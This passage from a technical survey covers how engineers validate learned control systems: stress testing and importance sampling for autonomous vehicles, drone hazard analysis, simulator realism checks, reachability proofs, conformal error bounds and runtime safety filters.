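The last figure shows how well the adversary learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck would crash. The adversary's errors were far less probable than those from the diffusion model, and it kept finding variations on a single pattern. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) had already described this tendency to repeat one type of failure and to find unavoidable crashes, and reduced both problems by building knowledge of driving into the search.

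The diffusion model's nine collisions were more varied and more probable. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, but better planning might have prevented the other five. Those five are good leads for engineers. However, Warner and colleagues took the size of the sensor errors from an assumed accuracy requirement, not from measurements of a real sensor, so nobody yet knows whether real sensors produce such errors.

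### Importance sampling

Adaptive stress testing produces examples of failures but does not estimate how often they happen. Importance sampling can estimate that frequency. The tester makes dangerous events more common in the simulator, then weights each run to correct for the change.

Suppose a driver cuts in dangerously in one approach out of 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 5 per cent of these cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.05, or five in a million. The tester changes the simulator so that the dangerous cut-in happens in half of all runs. The weight of a run with a cut-in is its real probability divided by its probability in the test:

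W = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

In 1,000 runs there are about 500 cut-ins and 25 crashes. The unweighted crash rate is 2.5 per cent, but the weighted rate is 25 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is again five in a million. Without the change, the tester would need about five million runs to see 25 crashes. The general formula is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) I(xᵢ)

where n is the number of runs, xᵢ is everything that the other road users do in run i, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if not.

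In real traffic, many vehicles make many choices, and the tester has to decide which ones to change. Liu and colleagues do it like this:

1. They fit a traffic model to recorded driving, which gives the normal probability of each manoeuvre.
2. At each time step, they multiply the probability of each manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test.
3. They pick the vehicle with the highest total and make its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. All other vehicles drive normally.
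4. They divide the normal probability of each changed choice by its probability in the test, and multiply these ratios over the whole run to get the weight.

For Autoware, this gave a rate of about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It also showed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

The method works badly if the tester makes the wrong events common. Suppose the car in the example also crashes half the time when someone crosses with a large umbrella, as someone does in one approach out of 10,000. The true crash rate is then 55 in a million, not five. If the changed simulator shows an umbrella only once in a million runs, 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate will stay at five in a million. If an umbrella appears and the car crashes, that run has a weight of about 200, and the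 estimate rises to about 20 per cent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of language models.

Liu and colleagues' method has this weakness because it estimates the danger of each manoeuvre from a model of human driving. It therefore adds situations that are difficult for people. A learned system may fail in situations that people find easy, and those situations stay rare in the test.

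In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues made importance sampling for self-driving cars much faster by training a network to decide when the surrounding vehicles should do something dangerous (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed at this because most of the training data contains almost no danger. They removed the uneventful moments, 99.3 per cent of all time steps, and trained only on the rest. Crashes in the resulting traffic were about 20,000 times as frequent as in the normal simulation, and the crash rate after weighting matched the normal one. An estimate that would have taken 190 million ordinary tests took 91,000 on average.

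*From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that engineers in industry already use related methods. One is subset simulation, which treats a one-in-a-million event as a series of steps, such as six that each have a one-in-ten probability. The engineers said the main difficulty is the large number of details that can vary in a scenario.

### A drone in the wind

Both search methods need a list of possible disturbances, and a hazard analysis can help engineers draw one up. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, an established method that treats accidents as failures of control and not only of components. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They divide the mission into phases and ask whether an action in each phase could be dangerous because it is missing, unnecessary, badly timed, too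 weak or too brief. They then disturb the simulation to see when such actions occur, and use the results to restrict the operating conditions or change the training.

The US Army funded a trial of this method on a simulated delivery drone, whose policy had trained for 20 million steps. The researchers tested how well the drone flew around an obstacle, and report 20 flights for each of the first three conditions below. The last result comes from slides by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*.

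| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% |
| Three trees close together, no wind | 90% |
| One tree, wind of 9 m/s | 55% |
| Wind of 18 m/s | 40% |
| Wind, after the researchers added wind to the training | 95% |

The slides call the 55 per cent condition heavy wind, while the paper calls it medium and uses "heavy" for 18 m/s. If the retest also used about 20 flights, the improvement from 55 to 95 per cent is too large to be explained by chance. The difference between 100 and 90 per cent is only two flights and could be chance. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent.

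A flight could also count as a "success" even if the drone violated its constraints. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 m from every obstacle. According to the slides, it did so in the baseline flights, but the later paper reports that it came closer without crashing. Senczyszyn and colleagues still call the policy safe to deploy in conditions close to the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with their requirement.

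The baseline score was 100 per cent, so the researchers found the trouble with wind only because they thought to test for it. The score of 95 per cent after retraining shows that more training could fix the problem. Neither score measures how the drone would cope with a disturbance that nobody listed, such as wet leaves stuck to a sensor. Retraining may also have made the policy worse at something that the researchers didn't test again.

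Testing combinations of disturbances is also a problem. The published results include wind and a cluster of trees, but not both together. The method's list has eight kinds of disturbance, including sensor noise, delays and fog. With five levels of each, there are 390,625 combinations, and testing each one 20 times would take almost eight million flights.

Engineers can get some evidence of how a policy will handle unforeseen disturbances by keeping a few kinds of disturbance out of training and using them only in the final test. A policy that handles several unfamiliar kinds well is more likely to handle the next one. This evidence is still weak, because somebody had to think of the test disturbances too.

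### How engineers validate a simulator

All these results depend on the simulator, so engineers have to check it too. One way is to compare its overall statistics with real ones. Liu and colleagues' simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is limited evidence that the simulator is realistic, because they had adjusted the rate of human errors in it until its crashes resembled the real statistics.

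Statistics can also match for the wrong reasons. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, gives the example of a vehicle that brakes hard equally often in the simulator and on the road. In the simulator it might brake for pedestrians who aren't there, and on the road for scraps of tyre. Urtasun runs Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks, and prefers a comparison of paired runs. Waabi records a real drive, rebuilds the scene in its simulator with the same vehicles, weather and light, and lets the same software drive again. The score is

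realism = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

where the distance is the gap between the real and the simulated path. Waabi's simulator scored 99.7 per cent.

This is a better test than comparing statistics because it checks whether the software does the same thing in the same situation. But an average of 99.7 per cent could come from 99 perfect matches and one scene that scored 70. Urtasun's five examples, with scores from 99.0 to 99.8, are ordinary lane changes, merges and exits. Small errors matter more in a near miss. If the distance is relative to how far the truck drove, 0.3 per cent of 300 m is 0.9 m, which could turn a near miss into a crash. Waabi also can't pair a simulated crash with a real one unless the real one has happened. The score supports the simulator's fidelity only for the kinds of scene that Waabi paired, although Urtasun calls it irrefutable evidence that the simulator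 is faithful.

Another check is whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that a learned simulator ranked six versions of a driving policy in the same order as tests with real vehicles did, for both dangerous lane changes and late braking. This is encouraging, but six versions is a small sample. In *PrimeSim* (2026), one world model ranked eight robot policies exactly as a conventional simulator did. Another scored the three best policies 12 to 18 percentage points too low, so an engineer using it to choose between good policies might have picked the wrong one. Neither result shows how the robots would perform in the real world, because both models were compared only with a simulator.

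*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends a harder test, which involves training a policy inside the world model to exploit the model's errors.

None of these checks works well for events that the company's vehicles have never encountered, yet simulating such events is the main attraction of the newest simulators. Waymo built its World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge range of videos to generate interactive scenes. Engineers can ask for a tornado, an elephant or a flooded street, and the model generates matching camera and lidar data. It can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation. But ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so the model has to predict what lidar would register near a tornado, and Waymo has no recording to compare with the result. Waymo told Axios that its internal tests show the highest realism to date (*Robotaxis are learning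 to drive in an AI-simulated world*), but it has not published a score like Waabi's. Such scenes can reveal failures worth investigating, but a good result in them is much weaker evidence that the car would cope with the real event.

### One model as driver, simulator and critic

A further problem with Waymo's tests is that the driver, the simulator and the critic (a program that looks for bad driving) all come from the same foundation model. Engineers adapt this model to each of the three jobs and then distil the results into smaller models. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes more generally that a single learned model can now serve both to train a policy and to check it.

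If the foundation model has learned little about people who use wheelchairs, the driver may predict their movements badly. The simulator may make them move as the driver predicts, and the critic may detect no problem with how the car passed them. If the driver and the critic each misjudge 1 per cent of situations, both are wrong in one situation out of 10,000 when their errors are independent, but in one out of 100 when they misjudge the same situations. In the second case, the critic finds none of the driver's mistakes.

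Waymo gives several reasons for the design. All three programs share one model's knowledge of the world, so improving it can help all of them. Small models distilled from a large one also perform better, which matters when the company simulates billions of miles. Finally, the model's readable outputs give the critic something definite to check. These are good reasons to use the design to build a better driver, but they don't show that the critic's mistakes are independent of the driver's.

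Waymo acknowledges that a driver without a strong critic risks "grading its own homework". It also uses information from outside the simulator, including real driving, feedback from passengers and residents, and the judgement of human experts. Waymo calls its on-board check of the planned paths independent, but it earlier described the foundation model as also producing signals for checking paths, so the separation may not be complete.

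Two outside experts are more worried. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models would "most certainly lead to deaths". Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University asked where the ground truth is when one AI system checks another. Waymo responded by citing its safety record, which includes far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have.

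Cummings' objection applies only partly to Waymo, which also learns from well over 100 million miles of real driving. A good record on the road is evidence that any shared blind spots have not yet caused many serious crashes in the places where Waymo operates. It is weaker evidence about a new city or a new version of the software. Nobody has shown that Waymo's three programs share important blind spots, but Waymo's posts contain no measurement that would rule this out.

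An independent check would need facts that don't come from the foundation model. Investigators could collect incidents from police reports, insurance claims and passengers' complaints, and count how many the critic had flagged and how many the simulator could reproduce. If the critic missed many incidents where the driver was at fault, that would be direct evidence of a shared blind spot.

The check would also need scenarios and a simulator from people outside the company. Liu and colleagues designed their tests for this purpose, and an outside tester can run them without knowing how the car works. An outside simulator also has errors, but they are less likely to match the driver's. Some runs should take place on a test track, with real sensors and real objects. Liu and colleagues did this with a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software, which passed the two scenario types they tried on their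 track.

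## Proving limits on what the combined system can do

A test in a simulator or on a track checks one starting point at a time. Testing that a car stops safely from 20 m and from 21 m doesn't establish that it will from 20.5 m, because a network's output can change abruptly in between. A proof can cover every distance from 20 to 21 m at once, along with every sensor error up to a stated size. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the car, so it applies to the real car only as far as the description matches it.

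### What a proof needs

The description used in the proof has four parts. A model of the dynamics gives the next state for each state and action. A model of perception gives the information the policy might receive in each state. The third part is the policy network itself, which can be used as it is because engineers know all its parameters. The fourth is a specification that defines which states are unsafe.

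In 2018, Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, worked through a simple case, a car on a straight road that must never reach a fixed obstacle. Its speed changes with the chosen acceleration plus a disturbance of limited size, which could stand for a slope or a worn brake. If B is the braking deceleration and D the largest disturbance, the car can always stop as long as

distance to the obstacle > v² / 2(B − D)

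A car that is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. If a disturbance can weaken its braking by 1 m/s², it needs 12.5 m. The car may accelerate only if it would still have enough room to stop at the end of its reaction time. The program KeYmaera X checks the proof that this rule is safe, but no algorithm can settle every problem of this kind, so developers have to combine automatic search with manual work.

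The result applies to any policy that obeys the condition, including one trained by reinforcement learning, provided that the equations of motion are accurate and the car's position is known. If a network estimates the position from images, the proof must also include a model of that network's errors.

### Reachability analysis at the crossing

Reachability analysis calculates the set of states a system could be in after each step, given a set of possible starting states. If none of the calculated sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the steps analyzed. The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so programs use simpler shapes that enclose them, such as intervals.

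Suppose a pedestrian is on the crossing and the car is 19 to 21 m away, travelling at exactly 10 m/s. The perception layer's estimate of the distance is wrong by at most 0.5 m. Every half second, the policy picks "stop" if the estimate is 16 m or less, and "go" otherwise. The program then calculates:

| Time | Distance | Speed | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 19 to 21 m | 10 m/s | Go |
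| 0.5 s | 14 to 16 m | 10 m/s | Go or stop |
| 1.0 s | 9 to 11.6 m | 7.5 to 10 m/s | Stop |

At 0.5 s the estimate could be anything from 13.5 to 16.5 m, so the program has to allow for both actions. A car that picks "go" travels another 5 m, and a car that picks "stop" travels 4.4 m and slows to 7.5 m/s. The last row encloses all these results. It includes a car 9 m from the crossing at 10 m/s, which needs 10 m to stop, so the proof fails.

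No real car could be in that state, because it would have to pick "go" at 14 m, which requires an estimate above 16 m and so an error of more than 2 m. The intervals record the range of distances and the range of speeds, but not which speeds occur at which distances.

The program can recover some of this information by splitting the interval at 15.5 m. A car nearer than that always gets an estimate of 16 m or less, so it brakes in time. A car farther away may pick "go", but it will still be at least 10.5 m from the crossing when it next chooses, and it needs only 10 m, so the proof now succeeds. However, the program must now follow two sets instead of one. If it had to split every set in two at every step, it would have over a million sets after 20 steps.

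A policy network is harder to analyse than a threshold at 16 m. A common method replaces each operation in the network with two straight lines, one never above its output and the other never below it. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) uses this method. The program combines the lines to obtain limits on the action. The gap between the lines tends to grow with the range of inputs. Any excess width in the limits at one step widens the range of inputs to the next, so the intervals can grow even when the real car behaves predictably.

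*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) measured this growth for a simulated rover that a small network steers towards a goal behind an obstacle. The paper compared NNV, a widely used program that encloses the states in boxes, with its own method, which lays a grid over the states and calculates, for each point, how close to the obstacle the worst possible errors could bring the rover. The set of states that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

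The grid avoids most of the excess, but each variable added to the state multiplies its size. With 100 values per variable, a grid has a million points for three variables and 100 million for four. A street with ten moving vehicles has far too many variables for this method.

### Why images have no simple specification

When a policy's input is a distance, a single range such as "14 to 16 m" can specify it. A camera image would need a range for every pixel. Estornell and colleagues point out that a slight change in the camera's angle can change every pixel. Ranges wide enough to allow for that would also include a huge number of images that no camera would ever produce, and the policy might do almost anything in response to those.

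There is also no equation that gives the image for each state. A pedestrian 15 m away looks different in a dark coat, in rain or behind a pushchair, and the car's position and speed don't capture these details. Estornell and colleagues avoid this problem in very simple scenes, such as a drawing of a swinging pendulum, by treating each part as a cut-out that slides or rotates. They can then calculate the range of values for each pixel from the range of angles. Nobody can list the parts of a street in this way, so researchers usually replace the camera and the perception network with something simpler.

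### A bound on the perception error

The simplest replacement is a limit on the perception layer's error, like the 0.5 m in the crossing example. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* describes a more general version, a perception contract. For each true state x, the contract M(x) is a set of outputs that the perception layer may produce, and it must meet two conditions. Conformance means every real output is in the set, in all the environments the contract covers. Correctness means the system stays safe whichever output in the set the policy receives.

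Reachability analysis can prove correctness, but engineers can only check conformance against data because it is a claim about real images. The paper's experiments with a simulated cruise control show how much safety depends on conformance. In 45 scenarios, perception errors had led to a safety violation. A correction based on a contract learned from data prevented 33 of the violations, and the researchers link the other 12 to outputs that the contract did not cover.

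Lin and colleagues used an error bound to analyse an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera on the wing, and a formula with two adjustable numbers turns the estimates into a steering command. The aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator, set bounds that included a given share of them, and assumed that the network would always make the worst errors those bounds allowed.

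The proof shows that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway if the errors in the camera's estimates stay within bounds that include up to 99.68 per cent of the test errors. With bounds that include 99.7 per cent, the same aircraft could leave the runway, but changing the two numbers in the formula made it safe again. The proof doesn't cover the remaining 0.32 per cent of errors. If the camera supplies ten estimates a second and large errors are independent, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one of the 200 estimates in a run has an error outside the bounds. The proof already allows for the worst errors within the bounds at every moment, so one larger error would probably do no harm, but a series of them might.

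A proof can cover dangerous cases that testing misses, as the rover shows. For a version with a conventional controller, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each starting state, with random errors. These runs missed many states from which the worst errors would cause a collision, because random errors tend to cancel out, while the worst errors all push the rover the same way. Some of these worst cases may never occur in practice, but a persistent error, such as one from a slightly misaligned camera, pushes the rover the same way every time.

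Engineers can also design the controller around the error bound from the start. *VISION-SLS* (2026) did this and kept a small lidar-equipped car safe in 100 per cent of simulated runs, compared with the 93 per cent reported for an earlier method. Its guarantee also depends on the error bound being valid.

### A table of error probabilities

Probabilistic model checking accounts for how often each error occurs, whereas a bound treats rare and common errors alike. Engineers divide the possible states into small tiles and count how often the perception layer gives each estimate in each tile. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability that the whole system reaches its goal or breaks a rule.

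The counts come from limited data, so *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives the model checker a confidence interval for each probability. The checker uses the worst value in each interval. If a detector missed the pedestrian in 10 of 100 images, the 95 per cent interval for its miss rate would run from about 5 to 18 per cent. At a miss rate of 18 per cent, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.18⁵, or roughly one in 5,000.

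The intervals contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95 per cent. If they do, the system is guaranteed to succeed with at least the calculated probability.

Peper and colleagues tried this on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the direction of thrust. They divided the states into 1,008 tiles and collected 100 images for each. Using the model checker, they proved that from either of two starting states they list, the car reaches the top within 200 steps with a probability of at least 99.91 per cent.

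These are easy starting states. In one, the car is already on the final slope at top speed, about four steps from the goal, whereas it normally starts at rest near the bottom of the valley. The result shows that the method can handle a learned policy that uses a camera, but not that the policy can do the difficult part of the task.

A low calculated probability doesn't prove that a system is dangerous either, because it may come from tiles that are too large. In a simpler task, where an agent moves towards a target, halving the width of the tiles raised the proven chance of success from 3.6 to 99.98 per cent.

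A more serious weakness for the crossing is that the model draws a new perception error at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Misses that last for a whole approach, like those caused by the dark coat, would make failures far more common than one in 5,000. Wider intervals would help little, because the model would still treat the errors as independent from step to step. Engineers could add "hard to see" to the state, but they would first have to know that dark coats cause these misses.

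*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to a system very similar to the one at the crossing. As a car approaches an obstacle, a YOLO network (a fast, widely used image detector) is used to detect it, and the controller selects no braking, light braking or full braking. If the network does not detect the obstacle, the car does not brake.

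### A generative model of images

Neither a bound nor a table works for a policy that maps images directly to actions, because the policy produces no estimate whose error engineers could measure. Researchers can instead train another network to generate the camera image for each state. The program then propagates the intervals through the image generator, the policy and the dynamics.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for four policies trained by reinforcement learning. In one task, a car in the CARLA simulator approaches a stopped vehicle. It starts 6 to 8 m away at 6 to 6.4 m/s, and its braking strength also varies. It must end up no more than 3.5 m behind the vehicle without hitting it. The image generator produces a 96 by 96 pixel greyscale image from the distance and speed.

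Earlier image generators also took random numbers as input to make the pictures more varied. The program had to allow for every value of these numbers, which made the intervals much wider. Geng, Li and colleagues removed the random numbers and trained the generator to produce pictures that lead the policy to the same action as the real ones. They also split the starting states into smaller cells, choosing each split by how much it changes the policy's actions.

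After analysing 20 steps, or two seconds of driving, the program had classified 44 per cent of the starting states as either always meeting the requirement or always breaking it. The other 56 per cent remained unknown. Seven other ways of splitting the cells left 61 to 96 per cent unknown. Most of the excess width came from the images, not from the equations of motion.

The proof applies only to the generated images, as Geng, Li and colleagues acknowledge. On the braking task, the car's path with generated images differed from its path with CARLA images by about 4 per cent of the range of each variable, averaged over 20 starting states. That is close, but an average does not set a limit on the difference. The generator also produces only one image for each distance and speed, so the proof covers one kind of light and one kind of vehicle, and does not cover pedestrians.

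The three experiments used different systems, so their computing times are only a rough guide to the cost of each method:

| Replacement for perception | Experiment | Computing time | What only data can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error bound | Taxiing aircraft (Lin and colleagues) | At most 2 s | Real errors stay within the bound |
| Error probabilities | Mountain Car (Peper and colleagues) | About 300 s to build the model | Errors have these probabilities and are independent from step to step |
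| Image generator | Braking car (Geng, Li and colleagues) | 800 s, the limit they set | Real images lead to the same actions |

If the policy uses a readable estimate, an error bound is usually the best place to start. It takes little work and, unlike the table of probabilities, allows for errors that persist.

### Conformal prediction

An error bound has to come from somewhere. Conformal prediction calculates one from data, together with a limit on how often new errors will exceed it, and requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, describe the standard method:

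1. Collect N calibration cases and record the size of the perception error in each. This is the case's score.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the allowed failure rate α, and multiply N + 1 by 1 − α. Round the result up to a whole number k. The bound is the k-th smallest score.

With 99 calibration cases and an allowed failure rate of 5 per cent, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest calibration score. If a new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. In 95 of those places it is no larger than the bound, so the chance that it exceeds the bound is at most 5 per cent.

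This figure is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With only 99 cases, an unlucky set can easily produce a bound that new errors exceed 7 or 8 per cent of the time.

A proof about a run needs a bound that holds at every step. Under the union bound, a basic rule of probability, the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, even if the errors are related. Engineers can therefore keep the total chance of an error exceeding its bound over 50 steps to 5 per cent by allowing 0.1 per cent per step. k is then (N + 1) × 0.999, and because k cannot be larger than N, they need at least 999 calibration cases. With exactly 999, the bound for each step is the largest error they recorded at that step. Such a wide bound makes the intervals grow faster, which may cause the proof to fail.

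Engineers can avoid this by treating a whole run as one case, scored by its largest error. Then 99 runs are enough, and the 95th smallest score covers all 50 steps. But the most difficult step then sets the bound for every other step. Geng, Waite and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the states into regions, each with its own bound, and sharing out the 5 per cent among them.

The test case was a simulated racing car, one-tenth of full size, that takes a corner using lidar. The perception errors were largest near the corner. The proof, which used 2,000 runs to choose the regions and set the error bounds, establishes with 95 per cent confidence that the car stays more than 20 cm from the walls for 50 steps, or five seconds. In 2,000 further runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 97.5 per cent of the time.

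That proof took about 212 hours of computing. The controller steers either fully left or fully right, so whenever the estimate could have either sign, the program has to follow both actions. Geng, Waite and colleagues merged similar sets to keep at most 25 at each step instead of 300. This cut the computing time to 49 hours but reduced the proven distance from the wall from 21 to 9 cm.

The allowed failure rate is also a problem for safety. Fulton and Platzer argue that an analysis must not ignore a disturbance just because its probability is 5 per cent, since it will probably happen at some point during a long drive. If a car passes many crossings a day, a proof that covers 95 per cent of approaches leaves out several a week. The car may well stop safely in those too, but the proof does not guarantee it. To reduce the allowed rate to one run in a million, engineers would need at least 999,999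 calibration runs.

### When the bound no longer holds

The calculation requires the new case to come from the same source as the calibration cases. More precisely, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Geng, Waite and colleagues therefore collect all their runs with the controller they later verify.

A new policy can break this condition even if the perception network stays the same, because perception errors depend partly on how the policy behaves, as they did for the racing drones. The reachability program would still run with the old bound and might report that the system is safe.

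Error bounds used in a proof may also no longer hold after engineers use the proof to improve a controller. Lin and colleagues found new steering values that keep the aircraft safe under the 99.7 per cent bounds, but they had measured those bounds on a fixed set of images. An aircraft using the new values may spend more time in positions where the network makes larger errors, so engineers would need to remeasure the errors with those values and repeat the proof.

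New conditions, such as fog or a different camera, have the same effect. The calibration data must match the conditions of use, but not necessarily those of training. In another experiment, Geng, Waite and colleagues calibrated on blurred Mountain Car images, which the perception network had not seen in training. The bounds were wider in places but still held in about 95 per cent of the test runs. Run-time safety filters that use conformal bounds also need calibration data that match the conditions of use.

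To check new conditions, Peper and colleagues propose collecting data in the new environment and calculating the probability that its error rates lie within the old intervals. In the target-reaching task, this probability was between 65 and 78 per cent when nothing had changed. It was zero in ten environments where they had shifted the estimates so far that the agent succeeded in about half of its runs or fewer.

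The evaluation left out smaller shifts because it was unclear whether those environments were outside the old model. Engineers would most need the check in those cases, since a shift that halves the success rate is easy to notice without it. The check also uses the median over all the tiles, so it could give a good result even if the old intervals were wrong for the few tiles next to a crossing.

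### Proofs for advanced AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that advanced AI systems in general should come with guarantees of this kind. Their framework has three parts. A world model, which need not be a learned predictor like those in earlier sections, describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or does so with at least a stated probability. They argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a system that could do great harm.

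The main objection is that the world model itself is unproved. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof can at best guarantee results for a rough approximation of the world, over short periods. Many of the most feared harms from advanced AI involve biology or human behaviour, which nobody can model in enough detail. For example, nobody could use an existing model of the human body to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless. Finding proofs faster does not answer this objection, because it does not make the model more accurate.

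Dalrymple and colleagues accept that any guarantee is relative to the world model. Proponents reply that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can deliberately allow for more than could really happen, just as an error bound of 0.5 m covers every smaller error. People can also inspect and test an explicit model, whereas the assumptions inside a trained network are hidden. Engineers can restrict an AI system to tasks that the model covers, and stop it if observations contradict the model.

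The reply is convincing for systems like the taxiing aircraft, where a few physical quantities determine whether the system is safe and engineers can measure the errors. It is much less convincing for an AI system that advises millions of people, because nobody knows how to set a cautious limit on what they will do with the advice. Caution also makes safety harder to prove. Slightly wider bounds made the proof fail for the aircraft's original controller, and the analysis of the braking car left most starting states undecided.

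## Checking and overriding the policy while it runs

Many systems have a safety filter as well, because proofs cover only the conditions in their models and tests cover only the cases that engineers tried. The filter is a program that checks each action just before the system carries it out, and blocks or replaces the action if it looks unsafe.

A filter can guard a human pilot or a neural network without any analysis of how either one works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had to predict only the flight path and whether a pull-up would still work,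 so it needed no model of the pilot.

### The parts of a filter

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that tests the proposed action, a scheme for choosing what to do if that action fails, and a fallback policy. Suppose a car is 14 m from an occupied crossing, travelling at 10 m/s, and its policy proposes "go". Its other actions are "slow", which means braking at 2 m/s², and "stop", which means braking at 5 m/s². For each action, the monitor calculates where the car would be half a second later and whether it could still stop before the crossing.

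| Action | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 9 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | Rejected |
| Slow | 9.25 m | 9 m/s | 8.1 m | Allowed |
| Stop | 9.6 m | 7.5 m/s | 5.6 m | Allowed |

"Go" fails because no later braking could stop the car in time, even though it would still be 9 m from the pedestrian when the action ended. A switching filter would use the fallback, "stop". Other filters pick the allowed action closest to the proposal, in this case "slow". If the car can brake at any rate, they would pick 0.9 m/s², which is just enough. Wang, Cohen and colleagues note that a switching filter intervenes as late as possible, but the motion becomes jerky if the policy keeps bringing the car close to the safety limit. Choosing the closest safe action gives smoother corrections.

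### The condition for a guarantee

A filter guarantees safety only if the system starts in a permitted state, the filter rejects every action that leads out of the permitted states, and the fallback can take over in any of them and keep the system within them indefinitely.

At the crossing, the permitted states are those in which the distance left is at least the stopping distance. Braking reduces both by the same amount, so "stop" keeps the car in permitted states until it stands still. But if the filter first acts when the car is 9 m away at 10 m/s, the car has already left the permitted states, and even with full braking it reaches the crossing at about 3 m/s.

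The permitted states therefore exclude some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid the wall.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the brakes. A filter that assumes braking of 5 m/s² might wait until a car travelling at 10 m/s is 10 m from the crossing before it intervenes. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car would reach the crossing at 4.5 m/s. Fulton and Platzer's rule avoids this by assuming the weakest braking, but a filter that does the same intervenes earlier on dry roads too.

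Stopping isn't always a safe fallback, for example in the fast lane of a motorway. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes fallbacks that keep to the safety limits while bringing the vehicle to a minimal-risk condition, such as standing on the hard shoulder. The review adds that the logic for handing control from one system to another can also fail, and that this gets little attention in research on safety algorithms.

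### A filter that uses the same faulty detector

The calculation at the crossing assumed that the filter had the pedestrian's true position. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter* that most research on safe control assumes a perfectly known state.

Suppose a car makes 10,000 approaches to an occupied crossing. In 200 of them the detector misses the person throughout, and in another 100 the policy fails to stop the car despite a correct detection. Without a filter, the car fails to stop 300 times. A filter that uses the same detector corrects all 100 of the policy's errors but none of the 200 misses, because it also treats the crossing as empty. Those misses would not appear in the filter's log or in a cost computed from the same detector.

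*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns of the same problem when a filter and a planner share a corrupted camera stream, map or internal state. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that a safety guarantee can be independent of the program that proposes actions and still depend on the program that estimates the state. For example, a filter that is valid for every possible policy may still depend entirely on one detector.

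One remedy is a fallback that works without the detector. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the system switches to a fallback that uses only its remaining reliable measurements when a monitor finds signs that the perception layer has become unreliable. The method also restricts normal operation so that this fallback is always possible. For example, a drone must always be able to land without its camera, because once on the ground it can stay safe by doing nothing.

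A car could apply the same idea by slowing down until it can stop within its radar's range, but only if the monitor first detects the problem. The monitor may well detect fog, which changes the whole image, but it could miss a person in a dark coat against a dark wall, because that image can look normal.

### Detecting danger and choosing an action

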